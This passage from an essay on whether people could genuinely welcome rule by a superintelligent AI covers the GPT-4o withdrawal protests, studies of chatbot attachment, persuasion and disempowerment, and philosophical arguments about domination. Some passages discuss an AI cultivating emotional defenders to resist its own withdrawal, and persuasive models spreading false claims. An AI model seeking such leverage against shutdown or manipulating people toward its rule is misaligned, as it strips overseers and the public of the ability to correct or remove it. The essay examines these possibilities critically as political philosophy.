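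Elsewhere, later generations have viewed a ruler more kindly than his victims did. In a 2019 Levada Center poll, 51% of Russians said they regarded Stalin with respect, sympathy or admiration. Hardly any of them had been adults under his rule, and they had grown up with stories in which he defeated Hitler. Most of the 51% chose respect, so this is mainly high regard for a dead leader, but they hold it without any threat from him.

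Many Taiwanese who grew up under Japanese rule remained fond of Japan. Lee Teng-hui, who became Taiwan's president in 1988, was born under Japanese rule in 1923, studied at a university in Kyoto and served in the Japanese army. He later said that he had been Japanese until he was 22, and he remained openly fond of Japan until his death in 2020. The Chinese Nationalist government that replaced the Japanese massacred thousands of people in 1947, which made the old rulers look better. Koreans of the same generation, who had lived under harsher Japanese rule, were generally much less nostalgic.

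The number of victims would matter too. The famine killed about a tenth of Ukraine's population, so almost everyone in the worst districts knew someone who had died. Colossus kills thousands in a world of billions. Within two generations, most children would have no relative who was killed and no neighbor who could tell them about the deaths. A few towns might still hate the machine a century later, while the rest of the world thought of its first week as distant history.

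### The version that survives

People sometimes become attached to rulers who coerce them, so the original argument, that coercion makes attachment impossible, is too strong. Some abused partners love the people who hurt them, some Soviet citizens wept for Stalin, and Lee Teng-hui loved a colonial power. A weaker version of the argument fits these cases. Threats do not create attachment by themselves, and they work against it when people take them as evidence that the ruler does not care about them. People can still become attached to a ruler that uses threats if they believe it means them well, though its direct victims will find this hardest to believe.

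On this version, Forbin is probably right about himself, since he watched Colossus kill his colleagues and lives under its constant surveillance. He would have less reason to predict the same feelings in a farmer in Peru whom the machine had never harmed, and less still in the farmer's granddaughter.

The weaker version also gives Colossus a reason to change its methods if it really wants love. Every execution creates a family with a grievance that may last three generations. Colossus could learn little about how people felt from the obedience it gets in return, since the hardest-hit districts of Ukraine voted most loyally. It would do better to stop making threats as soon as it safely could, and then find another way to convince people that it cared about them.

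## Attachment produced without threats, and whether it is genuine

Forbin's objection would not apply to an AI that never threatened anyone. Suppose Gwen's country had voted to put the AI in charge, and it had never executed anyone. For eleven years it had kept her company, supplied her father's drug and answered her doubts about its policies at any hour. She might come to love it, and fear would have played no part.

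Chatbots already offer companionship, personal help and political argument to hundreds of millions of people, and some users have become attached enough to fight for them. But no AI has yet had eleven years and the power of a government with which to build such attachment.

### The protests over GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT for most users. GPT-4o had been the default for more than a year, and many people liked its warmth. Thousands of them protested within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". The company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

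Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or friend, and 13% described depending on it for work. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the movement until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, the most common kind of reason was trust, emotional support or the relationship, which 37% mentioned. Only 2% of all posts clear enough to classify were mainly about finding an alternative.

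OpenAI accidentally ran something like the test for attachment when it took away an AI and offered a more capable one in its place. The result is hard to interpret because warmth is also a benefit, so a person who misses a friendly voice may be missing a service. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported that some users built their own versions of GPT-4o before OpenAI finally retired it. They may have wanted to save a particular companion, or a good imitation may have been enough for them.

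The protesters were also a small minority. The posts Wu studied came from 6,270 accounts, and those Lai studied came from 381. When OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Only paying customers could choose it, so the share among them was higher. And 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could be several hundred thousand people.

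Many protesters were angry about how OpenAI made the change as well as about what they had lost. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. Lai concludes that taking away the choice turned private grief into a campaign about rights. This fits the research on reactance. It also complicates the forecast that people will love an AI ruler, since these users loved an AI but still insisted on choosing which one they used.

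The protest's success may matter more for AI rule than the grief behind it, because people can overrule an AI only if they are able and willing to switch it off. In August 2025, customers who were fond of GPT-4o persuaded OpenAI to restore it, though there is no sign that the model had planned this. The OpenAI employee who posts as roon called it "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. A superintelligence could deliberately seek such defenders.

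### How people become attached

People often become attached to a chatbot without looking for companionship. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, compare this attachment to a friendship at work, which starts with a shared task and becomes personal later. For example, someone asks a chatbot for help with a tense email, complains about the colleague who caused it, and finds the reply comforting.

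Their main evidence is a study, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. Among those told to discuss personal matters, the preference for confiding in an AI rose by 11.6%, and the preference for confiding in a human fell by 10.3%. People who discussed impersonal topics hardly changed. These are stated preferences, so they don't show that anyone stopped calling friends. The New York Times reported that the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes, though unhappy people may also turn to it more.

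Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether an AI's behavior causes attachment. They adjusted an open model's internal activity to make it friendlier or colder by measured amounts. The friendlier versions joked, claimed to have feelings and confided in the user. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions, which each person talked to every weekday for four weeks.

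People with the friendlier versions felt sadder when conversations ended than people with the colder versions did, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and felt better understood, by 10 points. But their enjoyment faded. They found their AI 11 points more engaging than the other group did in the first session, and only 4 points more by the twentieth. Sadness at parting grew over the same weeks, mostly in the last one, when participants were about to lose daily access. The month of conversations did not measurably improve participants' psychological or social health.

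So an AI can deliberately produce some attachment, and the attachment can grow even as the pleasure declines. This partly answers the worry that people would tire of an AI ruler as they tire of any novelty. However, the effects were modest, and attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth. Making the AI friendlier than that reduced it.

### Users who call an AI "Master"

Some people go beyond affection and put themselves under an AI's authority. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a random sample of 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers used Claude to classify the conversations so that no researcher had to read them, and checked its ratings against human ratings on a smaller set.

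The researchers looked for conversations that could disempower users, which they defined as leading them to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. They also recorded conditions that make this more likely, including attachment, dependence and what they called authority projection. In severe cases of authority projection, users addressed the AI as "Master", "daddy" or "guru", asked its permission for everyday decisions and told it that it knew better than they did. The table compares Anthropic's published rates with figures from elsewhere.

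| What was counted | How common | Source |
|---|---|---|
| British adults who used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year | 33% | Kirk and colleagues |
| British adults who did so daily | 4% | Kirk and colleagues |
| ChatGPT users showing signs of heightened emotional attachment in a given week | 0.15%, or 1.2 million people | OpenAI, as reported by Platformer |
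| Claude conversations with severe attachment | 1 in 1,200 | Anthropic |
| Claude conversations with severe dependence | 1 in 2,500 | Anthropic |
| Claude conversations with severe authority projection | 1 in 3,900 | Anthropic |

The Claude figures count conversations, and a few devoted users could account for many of them. The last figure is also probably too high. In the second-largest group of conversations flagged for authority projection, the user was the master and the AI was the servant. Other flagged conversations were sexual role-play. People who sincerely regard today's AI as their master are therefore very rare.

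Anthropic notes that Claude was not pushing these users to submit. They asked it what to do, and it told them. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got more approval than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that people had acted against their own values or judgment, such as by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. But people who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations highly. A ruler that measured its success by how satisfied people said they were would have little reason to correct such beliefs.

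### AI persuasion

An AI could also argue people into supporting it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which 19 language models tried to change participants' minds on 707 political issues. Conversations lasted about nine minutes and moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points. In the experiment with a follow-up, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

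The models were most persuasive when they packed their messages with facts or apparent facts. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. The more persuasive versions also tended to be less accurate, and in the most persuasive combinations about 30% of the checkable claims were false. The falsehoods do not seem to explain the persuasion, since telling one model to make things up did not make it more convincing.

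A year later, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled people. One group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had helped choose the topics and researched them in advance. The AI still changed opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. When the researchers slowed it to human speed and made it write short messages, its advantage over coached debaters disappeared. The AI had been winning by supplying more information, apparently without any special insight into people.

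Five to ten months after the conversation, the effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A government that talked to people every day could keep renewing it, though nobody has tested whether the effect would grow over years of such conversations or whether people would stop listening. These experiments used ordinary policy questions, on which many people have no firm view. Persuading someone to support a higher tax is probably much easier than persuading them to give up voting, but a superintelligence would be a far better persuader than the models in these studies.

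### Affection and political support

This affection doesn't amount to support for AI rule. A man who calls a chatbot his wife may still want a human parliament, just as people love their relatives without wanting them to run the country. Similarly, far more Americans in the Rutgers survey used AI every day than would let it decide alone on a loan. Today's users can also close the app, so their attachment is not to an AI that could overrule them.

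Affection could still make AI rule easier to establish. An attached user might excuse a mistake that would alarm someone without that attachment, or believe the AI over its critics. If power were handed over gradually, a chatbot that people already relied on for comfort could come to make government decisions, such as who gets parole, and it would begin with the support of millions of users.

### Williams and Elster

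If Gwen stayed loyal to the AI after losing the drug, she would pass the test for attachment, which would show that she is sincere. But a man can sincerely love a woman who won him by secretly reading his diary and becoming what he wrote that he wanted, and most people would still think something had gone wrong. An AI could produce genuine love if "genuine" means only "sincere", but the word often means more than that, especially when a ruler cites people's love as proof that it deserves to rule.

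The English philosopher Bernard Williams proposed, in an essay published in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), that people's acceptance of a justification for power does not count if the coercive power being justified produced that acceptance. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), he suggested applying this idea by asking whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they had come to hold it. For example, a serf might believe that God chose his lord because a priest told him so, but he might well stop believing it if he learned that the lord paid the priest.

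Williams was writing about coercive power, so his principle does not obviously cover an AI that wins people over by charm. It would apply least to an AI that people loved before it governed anything. But an AI ruler has coercive power in reserve, because its decisions bind people who disagree. If it also runs the schools and the news, it can use its position to shape what people think of its rule. The question of how people came to their beliefs then applies to the AI as much as to the priest.

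In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster described a different fault, which he called adaptive preferences. These are wants that shrink to fit what a person can get, without the person choosing or noticing the change. He distinguished them from wants that people deliberately train themselves to give up, as the Stoics did, and from wants that change because people learn something. Suppose a villager has to move to a city and comes to prefer it. If he still prefers the city once he is free to go home, he has probably learned what cities offer, but if he then goes back to preferring the village, he had only adapted.

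Williams asks whether the ruler's power caused the acceptance, while Elster asks whether a lack of options caused it. A population might accept AI rule because it saw no way out, and its preferences would then be adaptive even if the AI had done nothing to encourage them. Another population might be free to leave but stay only because the AI had taught it lies about the outside world. Williams's test would identify this problem, but Elster's would not. Elster also doubted that human rulers could easily produce contentment on purpose, though a superintelligence might find it much easier.

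### A child, a patriot and a persuaded population

Hardly anyone would call a small child's love for their parents false, though both ideas can seem to imply that it is. The parents hold nearly all the power and did a great deal to produce the love, and the child cannot leave them. One reason people accept the love as genuine is that nobody uses it to justify the parents' authority. Parents are justified in stopping a toddler from running into the road because the toddler could be hit by a car, whether or not the toddler loves them. The love also usually survives when the child grows up, learns how infants form attachments and is free to move out, so it eventually passes both tests.

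Similarly, Sharma and colleagues count children's deference to their parents as disempowering only if it leaves the children with false beliefs or makes them act against their own values. A supporter of AI rule could say that adults are like toddlers beside a superintelligence. But parents are supposed to prepare a child to do without them, and their authority ends, whereas Gwen would still be in the AI's care at eighty.

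Patriotism is a harder case because states teach it. In the 1880s the French Republic made primary school free and compulsory. Many pupils in Brittany spoke Breton at home, and teachers punished them for speaking it in class while teaching them to love France. By Williams's principle, the resulting patriotism could not show that Paris had the right to govern Brittany. A Breton today can read about those punishments, vote for a regional party or move to Ireland. If she loves France anyway, her love is better evidence of that right than her great-grandmother's was. Someone who loved a worldwide AI government could not move away from it, and could read its critics only if it let them publish.

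Acceptance seems easiest to defend as genuine when true arguments persuade people. Suppose the AI never lies and convinces nearly everyone, by giving good reasons, that it governs better than people can. They understand exactly how they came to believe this, and knowing it does not weaken the belief. If Williams's principle ruled out acceptance of this kind, no ruler could ever justify itself by explaining its actions.

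A truthful AI could still give Gwen every fact that favors its rule and leave out the rest. People who have been told the truth also feel much the same as people who have not. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, false claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as true ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether listeners thought it had lied. Gwen therefore can't tell from her own conviction which kind of population she belongs to.

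She would need a check outside the AI's control, such as rival AIs arguing the other side or human experts who could test its claims. It would also help to know whether the AI could have persuaded her of the opposite view just as easily. If it could, her agreement is evidence that the AI is persuasive but little evidence that its rule is good.

### Sparrow's argument about freedom

Even if Gwen's love passes every one of these tests, the philosopher Robert Sparrow would say that she is not free. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) begins from a remark that the computer scientist Marvin Minsky reportedly made in 1970, that if people are lucky, computers "might decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow objects even to the lucky outcome, because a dog with a kind owner may be free to roam the house, but only for as long as the owner allows it.

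He takes his idea of freedom from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy. In Philip Pettit's version, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in some of the other's choices.

Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the powerful party to consider the other's interests as the other sees them. A democratic law can restrict people without dominating them, because they can challenge it and eventually vote out the government. A master who can interfere arbitrarily with someone dominates that person even if he never does so.

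Sparrow considers several ways a friendly AI might escape this charge. It might interfere only for people's own good, but a benevolent dictator might do the same, and people would lose their freedom as soon as the dictator's mood changed. It might instead ask people what they want and do it. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but points out that nothing would make a superintelligence keep listening, since it could defeat any attempt to limit its power.

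The hardest case for him is an AI that is certain never to want to harm anyone. He admits that this pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He answers that such an AI could still harm people if it wanted to, so they would remain at its mercy. Only an AI unable to act against them would leave them free, and he doubts that anyone could build one. Making an AI's motives permanent could also make permanent a mistaken idea of what people need.

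This argument does not depend on how anyone feels, so it applies equally to a population that adores its ruler. Feelings are only evidence of whether people are free. Pettit suggests an "eyeball test", in which free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects people to fail this test with an AI, because they would have good reason to pander to it. But the test assumes that people can usually sense when someone has power over them. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, the friendlier versions of the AI seemed more like a friend than a tool. People who felt that way about an AI ruler might pass the test without noticing that it had power over them.

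### What supporters of a handover can reply

Scott Alexander and others who favor a handover have a good reply. They can accept Sparrow's definition of domination and ask what refusing AI rule would achieve. By that definition, a superintelligence dominates people because of what it could do to them, whether or not it governs. Once one exists, refusing its offer to govern would leave people at the mercy of both it and human rulers. A woman whose husband, employer and local police can all interfere with her life as they please might be much freer under one distant master who kept the others away from her.

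Sparrow does not deny that people should agree to become an AI's pets in some circumstances, though he would call that prospect a threat rather than a promise. His main conclusion is that a real chance of superintelligence is a reason to reconsider AI research altogether. The reply does not affect that conclusion, because it becomes strong only after someone has built the machine.

Even then, a superintelligence that had rivals and controlled no army or courts would have less capacity to interfere than one that governed, and a handover would remove whatever checks were left. The reply is therefore most convincing for people whose present rulers already do as they like with them, and less convincing for people in a country like Denmark, who would give up much more because their government is constrained.

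In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), the philosopher Thomas Simpson raises a deeper objection to this view of freedom. He argues that if the mere capacity to interfere is enough for domination, no citizen of any democracy is free, because the other citizens could always band together against them. A republican can answer that millions of strangers would first have to agree on a plan, whereas a single AI could act alone. That answer preserves most of Sparrow's case, but anyone who gives it accepts that the likelihood of interference matters as well as the possibility. Supporters of a handover can then argue that a well-aligned AI would be less likely to abuse its power than any human government.

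### Whether being welcome would justify the AI's rule

Colossus predicts how people will feel, and the prediction could come true without giving Colossus any right to rule. A free and secret ballot thirty years into its reign would be excellent evidence of whether people welcomed it. If 95% voted to keep it, the prediction would be correct, even if every voter had learned history from the AI and talked to it every night since childhood.

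The same ballot would be much weaker evidence that the AI's rule was justified. How much weaker depends on what justifies power. Someone who judges governments purely by results would not need the vote, because ending famine and disease would be enough. Williams thinks acceptance matters, but he would want to know what had produced it. Sparrow would object even to a unanimous vote if the voters could not reverse it later.

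People's welcome would count most if they had heard capable opponents of the AI, could live somewhere it did not govern, and could remove it at the next election. But an AI that voters could readily remove would not be a ruler in the sense used here, so people already under an AI's rule could never meet all three conditions. A vote held before a handover could come closer, but it would record only the views of those who took part, and the AI would go on to govern and raise everyone born after them.
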